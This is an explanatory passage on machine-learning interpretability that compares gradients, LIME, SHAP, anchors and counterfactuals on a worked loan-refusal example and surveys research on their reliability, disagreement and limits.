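Steerling-8B does well on benchmarks for a model with such constraints. Its average performance comes within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because those models had more training, the gap doesn't show the effect of interpretability alone. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module, using the same amounts of computing power. Across a thousandfold range, the module caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale.

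If this also holds for larger models, it weakens the argument that a capable language model has to be opaque. But eight billion parameters is small by current standards, and a fixed loss over the tested range does not prove that the loss stays fixed in much larger models.

Even 33,000 concepts can't cover everything in human language, so the design includes an "unknown" channel for the information they miss. Suppose the score for the word "refuse" is 4.0, with 2.0 from a concept for late payments, 0.5 from one for debt and 1.5 from the unknown channel. The parts add up exactly to the score, but no named concept accounts for more than a third of it. Madsen and colleagues report that more of the prediction went through concepts in larger models, which should reduce this problem without eliminating it.

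The exact breakdown also covers only the last stage. Before that, an ordinary deep network turns the text into concepts, and knowing that "late payments" contributed 2.0 does not explain how the network applied that concept to Ana. Steerling-8B can also trace outputs back to words in the input, which may help someone notice that it processed her file incorrectly, but those words don't explain the calculation between the text and the concept.

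Suppressing a concept also does not guarantee that the information behind it is gone. The risk officer might switch off every concept related to neighbourhoods to stop them influencing loan decisions. But information about neighbourhoods could still affect the result through the unknown channel, or through a concept with a seemingly unrelated name, such as "commuting". She would have to compare decisions for applicants from different neighbourhoods to find out.

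## How post-hoc methods explain one prediction

A lender that can't read the reasons for a refusal directly from its neural network can use a post-hoc method. Five of the best known are gradients, LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. All except gradients need only the model's outputs, so they give the same answers for the lender's tree and its original two-unit network, which make the same decision for every applicant. In the calculations below, a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

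### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. The tree has no useful gradient, because its output is always either 0 or 1. The network has a score, h1 + h2, and an applicant is refused if that score reaches 3. For Ana, both units are above zero, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the score near her input is 4m + 2d + 2j. The gradient is therefore 4 for the missed payment, 2 for debt and 2 for a short time in the job.

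These numbers describe the score, not the decision. Clearing Ana's debt would lower her score from 6 to 4, which is still a refusal. The readable version of the network, which makes the same decisions from a different score, has a gradient of 1, 0 and 0 for Ana. (Its second unit sits exactly at zero, where software conventionally takes the slope to be zero.)

The gradient for a short time in the job is 2, even though Ana has been in hers for years, because it measures how the score would respond to a change in that feature. Some variants measure what her actual answers contributed. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 4, 2 and 0. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, such as an applicant who answers no to everything. It averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to Ana's answers, then multiplies that average by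 the feature's change from the baseline. The second unit is off for the first half of the line, so the result is 3.5, 1.5 and 0. These add up to 5, which is Ana's score of 6 minus the baseline's score of 1.

### LIME

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input:

1. Make altered copies of Ana's application.
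2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, usually larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Find the formula a + b₁m + b₂d + b₃j with the smallest weighted squared error.

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the explanation. If all eight combinations count equally, each coefficient is the refusal rate with a feature present minus the rate with it absent. The model refuses everyone with a missed payment and a quarter of the rest, so b₁ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It refuses three-quarters of those with high debt and half of those without, so b₂ is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and b₃ is also 0.25.

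Other neighbourhoods give other answers:

| Neighbourhood | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All eight, with the weight halved for each change from Ana | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Only Ana and her three one-change neighbours | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, time in the job counts twice as much as debt. A new job affects the decision only for people with high debt and no missed payment, who are quite similar to Ana, while debt affects it only for people with a new job and no missed payment, who are less like her. In the last row, neither matters, because changing either one alone would not reverse her refusal.

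All three formulas are correct fits, and nothing in the model determines which neighbourhood to use. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs can give different results. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, a 2025 paper that proposes a different method, warns that a straight-line fit may fail when the model is highly non-linear. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP as part of a test for whether a model treats different groups equally, and found SHAP more stable.

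### SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between Ana's prediction and the average prediction among her features. The model predicts 1 (refusal) for five of the eight combinations, so the average is 0.625. Ana's prediction is 1, so the difference to divide is 0.375.

Someone who learns Ana's answers one at a time would start by putting her chance of refusal at 0.625. Learning that her debt is high would raise it to 0.75, since the model refuses three of the four combinations with high debt. Her long-held job would lower it to 0.5, and her missed payment would raise it to 1. In this order, debt contributes +0.125, the job −0.25 and the missed payment +0.5.

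A different order would give different contributions, so SHAP averages over all of them:

| Order of learning | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, d, j | +0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| m, j, d | +0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| d, m, j | +0.25 | +0.125 | 0 |
| d, j, m | +0.5 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| j, m, d | +0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| j, d, m | +0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| **Average** | **+5/12** | **+1/24** | **−1/12** |

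The averages add up to 9/24, or 0.375. For n features, the general formula is:

```
score of feature i = sum, over every set S of the other features, of
    |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have Ana's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

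Lloyd Shapley devised this formula in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule that has all of a short list of properties that seem fair, including that the shares add up to the total, that players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and that a player who never contributes gets nothing. With many features there are too many sets to go through, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample. One common version, KernelSHAP, does this by fitting a linear formula with special weights, so it is closely related to LIME.

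#### The baseline and correlated features

SHAP scores depend on whom the lender compares Ana with. If the lender compares her with a single applicant who answers no to everything, the missed payment accounts for the whole difference, so the scores for missed payment, debt and new job are 1, 0 and 0. If the lender compares her with an approved applicant whose only problem is a new job, the scores are 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. Debt matters more in this comparison because the lender would have rejected that applicant if they also had high debt.

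The lender must also decide how to fill in the features outside S. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, regardless of Ana's known answers, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share those answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They agree for Ana because all eight combinations are equally common.

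Suppose instead that high debt and missed payments always go together, so that half the applicants have both and half have neither. Time in the job is still independent of the other two. The versions now differ:

| Version | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +11/24 | +1/12 | −1/24 |
| Conditional | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |

The conditional version attributes as much of the prediction to debt as to the missed payment, because anyone who knows one can infer the other. The interventional version separates their effects, but it has to run the model on applicants who don't exist, such as someone with high debt and no missed payments. If the lender wants to know how the model uses its inputs, the interventional version seems better, provided the model gives sensible predictions for these impossible applicants.

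### Anchors

An anchor is a simple rule that Ana satisfies, and others who satisfy it usually get the same decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes anchors with two measures. Precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as Ana, whereas precision in monitoring compares predictions with true outcomes. Coverage is the share of all applicants who satisfy the rule.

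| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 1 | 0.25 |
| High debt | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| High debt and a long-held job | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The software looks for a rule with wide coverage among those that are precise enough. For Ana, "missed payment" is the best rule on both measures. But if the lender accepted a precision of 70%, "high debt" would also qualify, with equally wide coverage. Ana might then conclude that her debt had caused the refusal.

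An anchor with a precision of 1 resembles a sufficient reason but gives a weaker guarantee. Precision covers only applicants who occur in practice, and the software normally estimates it from a sample, which can miss rare exceptions. Marques-Silva reports that, in the vast majority of cases, the feature sets that Anchors and similar methods produce are not sufficient for the prediction.

### Counterfactuals

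To find a counterfactual explanation for an input x, software looks for the smallest change v for which the model's decision on x + v differs from its decision on x. For Ana, that change is still removing her missed payment.

The software can check all eight combinations in this example. With many features, it has to use an approximate search, which may not find the nearest combination that the model would approve. It might correctly report that the model would approve Ana if she had no missed payment and low debt, even though having no missed payment would be enough.

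Even an exact search can end in a tie. Bea, who has a missed payment, high debt and a new job, needs two changes. She could have no missed payment and either low debt or a long-held job. The lender can report both options, or define distance so that one counts as nearer, for example by treating several more years in a job as a bigger change than paying off a debt. Nothing in the model determines which the lender should do.

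### Ana's explanations side by side

| Method | What it measures | Missed payment | High debt | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | The tests the tree applied | tested | tested | not tested |
| Gradient | Change in the network's score | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| LIME, all eight | Average effect across all applicants | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, one change | Effect of a single change to Ana's file | 1 | 0 | 0 |
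| SHAP | Share of the difference from the average prediction | +5/12 | +1/24 | −1/12 |
| Anchor | A rule that leads to refusal | in the rule | not in it | not in it |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that reverses the decision | change to no | keep | keep |

Every method that gives numbers ranks the missed payment first, but the methods disagree about the rest. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because the signs mean different things. LIME's 0.25 for time in the job means that a new job tends to lead to refusal, while SHAP's −1/12 means that Ana's long-held job counted in her favour.

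Most of the remaining disagreement arises because the methods are designed for different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually badly posed, since each is correct under its own assumptions. They want researchers to publish those assumptions along with the scores. The choice of method still matters, however. If Ana wants to know whether paying off her debt would get her the loan, the counterfactual shows that it isn't enough, while the gradient could easily mislead her.

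*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between attribution methods to interactions and dependence between features. Ana's case has only interactions. Debt matters only for applicants with a new job and no missed payment, and the methods divide this joint effect differently. GRANITE splits the inputs into regions where such effects are as small as possible. For the lender, the obvious split is by missed payments. The model refuses every applicant who has missed one, so within that group LIME and SHAP both give debt and time in the job a score of zero.

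### Should irrelevant features get a score?

SHAP gives some weight to Ana's debt and her time in the job, although neither could have changed her result. Logicians call a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one sufficient reason that can't be shortened. By this definition, only Ana's missed payment is relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva started a long dispute about Shapley values with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They showed that even exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature zero. A follow-up, *Explainability is Not a Game*, examined every possible yes/no model with four yes/no features. For more than 99% of these models, Shapley values gave an irrelevant feature a nonzero score on at least one input, and for more than 55% they ranked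 an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

The article's main example is more worrying than Ana's. A college uses a tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for arts students from elsewhere, and none for the rest. For a science honours student from an urban home, honours status alone determines the prediction. Yet SHAP gives her honours status a score of 0, her field −0.5 and her home +0.08.

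The score for honours status is zero because opposing effects cancel. When her field is unknown, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number, because a few arts students do so much. When she is already known to study science, learning it raises the number from 0.5 to 1. If the college changed the predictions for those arts students from seven and four to three and two, the score for honours status would rise to 0.28, the largest of the three, even though the tree would treat honours students the same way as before.

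In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that no minimal set of changes that alters a prediction includes an irrelevant feature, and argue that such a feature should therefore have no importance. On this basis, they reject a possible defense of SHAP, which is that relevance and Shapley values measure importance differently, so a mismatch between them is not an error.

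The reply is right about what SHAP calculates. To someone who doesn't yet know about the missed payment, a long-held job does make a refusal less likely, and −1/12 averages that effect with the cases where the job makes no difference. But the critics have the better argument when the lender calls these scores "importance" and sends them to Ana, because she will naturally read a positive score for debt as a reason to pay it off.

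Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, quote a second defence of SHAP, based on its record. Supporters credit SHAP with contributing to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and point out that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That answers the point about citations, but the discoveries are a better argument, because a scientist can use a rough score to choose what to test next, and the test will expose a bad lead. Ana, however, has no such test to check her score against.

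Létoffé and colleagues also propose a fix that keeps Shapley's formula but changes the values it divides. A set of features is now worth 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Ana's scores become 1, 0 and 0. Bea's become 2/3 for the missed payment and 1/6 each for debt and the new job, because her debt and new job together are also enough for a refusal. Checking whether a set is sufficient can be very hard for a complicated model, so for such models their tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. The guarantee then covers only that sample.

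The paper compares the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average similarity ranged from 0.84, for a decision tree that classifies irises, to 0, for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The paper describes these results as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the smallest datasets but reasonable for many of the others. The comparison can't show which ranking is more useful to people.

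### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They worried instead when methods gave different top features, ranked features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

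The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on German credit data, which has 20 features to COMPAS's seven, and worse still on news text. On the news text, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank.

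On the COMPAS and credit data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but these two consistently disagreed with the first two. The likely reason, which Ana's figures illustrate, is that plain gradients measure how changing an answer would affect the prediction, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients measure how much her actual answers contributed to it.

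On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which divided each picture into patches, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of almost zero.

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and Gradient × Input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Other participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

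Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to do so. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The group is small, but its reliance on intuition is worrying. People often want an explanation to find out whether a model is doing something strange, and someone who always picks the explanation that looks sensible will tend to miss it.

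*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same problem in credit risk. Over 100 test cases, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them rather differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, was eleventh for SHAP. The system passed only the top four features to a language model, which wrote the explanation, so the choice of method can determine whether an explanation mentions home ownership.

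Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP attributions across models that make the same predictions. The lender's tree and its earlier rival, which swaps the roles of missed payments and time in the job, differ on some applicants but both refuse Ana. For the rival, SHAP gives her missed payment and her debt 7/24 each, and her time in the job −5/24. Debt gets seven times as much as it does for the tree, which is right because the rival would approve her if she paid it off.

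## What can be concluded from a post-hoc explanation

The lender's tree and the rival model both reject Ana, but her SHAP scores differ between them. If she knew that the lender used one of these two models, she could tell which from her scores. Usually she knows much less, and what she can conclude from an explanation depends on which other models the lender could be using.

In the loan example, a model can refuse or approve each of the eight combinations of features, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Half of these refuse Ana. The table shows how many models remain possible after she receives an explanation, assuming she knows the eight combinations are equally common.

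| What Ana learns | Models still possible |
|---|---|
| The refusal alone | 128 |
| Counterfactual: the model would approve her without the missed payment | 64 |
| Anchor: "high debt", with a precision of 75% | 48 |
| Anchor: "missed payment", with a precision of 100% | 16 |
| Exact SHAP scores: +5/12, +1/24 and −1/12 | 1 |

The SHAP scores identify the lender's rule completely. Ana would never see this by looking at them, but a computer could calculate the scores for all 128 models and find the only match.

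This works because the example is tiny. With 30 yes/no features, the number of possible models has more than 300 million digits, and 30 scores aren't enough to identify the model.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in November 2026) turn this kind of counting into a definition that also works for infinitely many models. They start from what the recipient already knows, such as that the lender uses a decision tree with at most three levels. From the models that fit this knowledge, they take all those that give Ana her actual prediction, and then the smaller group that also gives her the same explanation.

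Suppose we draw a random sample of other applicants and list every pattern of predictions that each group of models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if, for at least some samples that could realistically come up, the smaller group can produce fewer patterns. Ana can then rule out some way the model might have treated other people that she couldn't rule out from her refusal alone.

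An explanation meets this low standard even if it settles the model's behaviour only for people almost identical to Ana, but ruling out a few models isn't enough. Suppose a tree tests the exact amount of an applicant's debt, and Ana learns that the gradient at her amount is zero. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so she can conclude that no jump falls exactly on her amount. That excludes some trees, but the remaining ones can still give any outputs for any sample of other applicants.

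### Changing a model without changing its explanation

The negative results all rest on the idea that, if a model can be complicated enough, someone can alter it in a very small region to produce any explanation without changing its predictions for anyone in the sample.

This is easiest to see with gradients. Let t be the difference between an applicant's debt and Ana's, and add 0.001 × sin(10,000t) to the model's score. This changes the score by at most 0.001 and leaves Ana's own score unchanged, but it raises the gradient at her debt by 10. The proof restricts a term like this to a range of debts so narrow that nobody else in the sample falls inside it, so everyone else's predictions stay exactly the same, whatever gradient Ana receives.

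SHAP can also be fooled, even though it uses predictions from all over the data. Ana's scores depend only on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for people who share at least one exact value with her. If the features are amounts measured to arbitrary precision, a random sample will contain no such people. A tree of unlimited depth can then give each person in the sample their own tiny leaf, with any prediction, without changing Ana's scores.

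A "weak" counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision from the original, and a "strong" one is guaranteed to be the nearest such input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | a differentiable function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
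| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are exceptions because they describe a whole region. A perfect anchor guarantees the decision for everyone who satisfies the rule. A strong counterfactual guarantees that everyone closer to Ana than the counterfactual gets the same decision as she does. But software usually can't give either guarantee because it relies on samples and approximate searches.

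Günther and colleagues prove that wherever one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too (for anchors, provided that they don't overlap). For example, a risk officer who knew only that the model was a decision tree couldn't rule out any pattern of predictions for the next sample, even if she had SHAP scores for 10,000 applicants.

The paper's informal conjecture is that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. This is a problem for post-hoc methods, because their main appeal is that they apply to models too complicated to read. They are most reliable for a model like a shallow tree, which people can understand largely without them.

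The line between simple and complex is less clear than the table suggests, though. Every real tree has some maximum depth, so the distinction depends on whether the recipient knows a useful limit. The proof for SHAP requires a sample larger than the number of leaves the tree could have, which is eight for three levels but over a billion for 30. An explanation can therefore count as "informative" when it tells Ana something about a billion applicants taken together but nothing she could use. The theorems also assume continuous features, so they don't apply to the lender's yes/no table, and real credit data usually mixes continuous and yes/no features.

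### Attributions that do no better than guessing

A more practical standard is whether an explanation answers a particular question, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods with two properties. The attribution scores for a prediction must add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution score must also depend only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

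Suppose a different lender scores applicants only on income, x, which runs evenly from 0 to 10. Here are two models it might use:

```
Model A:  score = 10 − 2|x − 5|
Model B:  score = 3x − 10
```

Models A and B both give a score of 8 to an applicant with an income of 6. Both have an average score of 5, so SHAP gives income +3 for both. If her income rises to 7, her score falls to 6 under model A and rises to 11 under model B. The +3 is correct for both models, but it doesn't show whether a higher income would raise or lower her score.

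Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways a model might behave near an input, there are models that behave in each way and have the same attribution. This holds if the comparison population includes some people outside the range of changes in question and the type of model is flexible enough to bend, as ReLU networks are. If a rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time when the true answer is yes, its guaranteed accuracy when the true answer is no can be at most 10%. Answering "yes" at random nine times in ten, without looking at the attribution, would do equally well.

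The problem also occurs in simple models. For a family of one-feature curves, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs in a quarter to a half of cases.

It is no safer to conclude from a zero score that a feature had no effect. The paper cites researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their conclusion may have been true, but it doesn't follow from the values. In the earlier college example, the one feature that determined the science honours student's prediction had a score of zero.

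Explanation methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in a proof, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular and three of them images. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by running the models on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

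The relative success of gradients is consistent with the table above. A gradient always accurately predicts the effect of small enough changes to the input, but without a limit on how fast the slope can change, nobody knows how small those changes must be. On simple tabular data, trained networks are often nearly linear over the range that matters, so gradients can stay accurate across it.

A much more direct method is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. A computer can usually do this quickly.

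*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking of correlated features from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if high debt and missed payments nearly always occur together, two training runs may produce equally accurate networks, one relying on debt and the other on missed payments. A ranking that is faithful to each network will then change when the lender retrains, even if the applicants have not changed.

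### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

For images, researchers usually display attributions as a heatmap, or saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. When the brightest pixels fall on a bird, the map looks like good evidence that the network recognised it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

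Saliency maps from plain gradients changed when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. With Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the input image, because both methods multiply by the input and so leave traces of the image in the map.

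In a second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network learned nothing general about the digits in the pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

Failing these tests is weak grounds for discarding a method, because the result depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, and both passed. When a bird is the only thing in the picture, an outline of the bird may be hard to tell apart from a faithful map.

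Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults in the test. It gives maps better scores for changing, so a method that outputs random noise scores extremely well. Also, scrambling only the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake unhighlighted both before and after the scrambling. They also covered up parts of images to see which parts affected the prediction. By that measure, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients.

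These tests therefore can't rank methods. They still show that a convincing map is weak evidence by itself, since the methods also produced sensible-looking maps for networks that had learned nothing.

### Finding cues that a model should not use

Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed serious faults in models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network and an older type of image classifier called a Fisher vector classifier. Both performed very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a picture of a horse, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a small text tag gave the picture's source.

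About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Accuracy on the test pictures couldn't reveal that the classifier relied on the tag, because those pictures had the tags too. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's prediction, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

An explanation of a single prediction was enough to start this successful investigation, but the cutting and pasting established that the model relied on the tag. In the same paper, the neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that software adds to make pictures square. The researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. They found it only when a program grouped the heatmaps from the whole dataset by similarity.

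In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted spurious cues in training images so that they knew what an explanation should reveal. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, every image in one category had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to that category more than 85% of the time.

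When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at pictures that contained it, the heatmaps from faulty networks highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between these heatmaps and an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is identical. The heatmaps were much less useful for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

Heatmaps from normal networks also highlighted the tag, even though these networks ignored it. On the same X-rays, the similarity of these heatmaps to the ideal map was between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it, but it is a reason to try removing the tag.

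Someone who doesn't know about the cue may have only pictures without it. On hand X-rays without the cue, three of the four methods gave maps with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 between faulty and normal networks. This is weak similarity by the paper's own guide, so the maps did differ. But an engineer who has only a faulty network can't make that comparison, and her maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. In an accompanying study of 200 participants, people who hadn't been warned about the cue did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the three kinds of explanation tested.

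In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) showed that differences between heatmaps can carry information about whether a network is faulty, even when people can't see it. For each type of cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained another model to tell from an explanation whether a faulty or a normal network had produced it. On networks it hadn't seen, this model was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right for 80% to 89% of explanations that listed the most influential training pictures.

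This weakens the claim that explanations contain nothing useful about unknown cues. But it doesn't give the engineer a detector, because the researchers trained the second model using networks in which they had planted the fault. To train a similar model, she would need examples of the fault she was trying to discover.

More recent methods go beyond a single heatmap. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to regions of specific training images, and report that this reveals planted patches that ordinary attribution misses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and uses statistical tests to compare models' rankings of the blocks across a whole dataset, which is closer to monitoring explanations than to reading a single one.

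Some explanation methods also still fail in basic ways. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of faces with increasingly strong shortcuts, so that the classifiers relied less and less on the real content. An explanation method should then give real concepts lower scores. One method, PCBM, gave them higher scores, and the correlation between these scores and the classifiers' accuracy on pictures without the shortcut was −0.84. On a second dataset, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

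### How far the negative results go

One objection to the theorems is that they describe the worst case. A lender doesn't pick its model at random from all differentiable functions, and training may favour smooth ones. The experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues support this objection for gradients and LIME on simple tabular data, but not for SHAP or for images.

The informativeness theorems also set a very strict standard of proof, which requires Ana to be able to exclude some behaviour with certainty. Ordinary accuracy testing would struggle to meet that standard, since a model that is right about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants could still be wrong about any particular person outside the sample. People reasonably rely on such tests anyway, because a random sample supports conclusions that are probably true. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their framework to future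 research. Under that version, large collections of explanations might count as more informative, but it would probably change less for Ana, who has one explanation and one decision to make about her savings.

A more constructive reply is to supply, along with the explanation, the missing knowledge of how stable the gradient is near the input. If the lender could guarantee that the gradient for debt stays almost the same for everyone whose debt is within $1,000 of Ana's, she could safely work out the effect of paying off $500. The theory shows that gradients become informative once they are known to be stable around the input.

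*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of guarantee that works with any attribution method. The procedure keeps the features that an explanation selects as important, hides the rest, and records the prediction. It then reveals a few of the hidden features at random and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead turtle from only the parts of a photograph that LIME selected, but predicted a coral reef when three more parts were visible.

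A sample of 738 trials is enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. The guarantee applies only to versions of the same input with parts hidden, so Ana couldn't use it to predict what would happen to an applicant with less debt.

Hiding features has its own problem. A network may never have been trained on partly hidden inputs, so its response may show only how it handles strange inputs. Madsen and colleagues make this objection to many post-hoc methods. They accept that such methods can work, but argue that ordinary training doesn't ensure it. They propose hiding parts of the input during training so that the model learns to handle missing words. A lender that buys a finished model from another company usually can't do this.

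An explanation can be useful without proving anything. Günther and colleagues say that their results don't make local explanations wrong or useless, and that such explanations can serve as a rough guide for debugging or exploring data. For example, the horse classifier's heatmap made the researchers suspicious, and they tested that suspicion on the model itself. The lender's risk officer can test her suspicions in the same way, and she will lose an afternoon if an explanation is misleading.

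Ana can't run the model, so she must rely on what the lender sends her. Whoever supplies an explanation can manipulate it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that outsiders who see only predictions and explanations may need a very large number of both to check the explanations.

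## What an explanation does for the people who receive it

Ana might use the lender's explanation to argue that the refusal was a mistake, or to decide what to change before she applies again. A loan officer who reads the same explanation has to decide whether to follow or overrule the model's recommendation. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for the others.

| Purpose | Question | What the reader needs |
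|---|---|---|
| Contesting | Was this refusal a mistake? | Evidence of an error in this decision |
| Changing the outcome | What should I do before I reapply? | An action she can take, which still works when she reapplies |
| Relying on the model | Should I follow this recommendation? | A way to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones |

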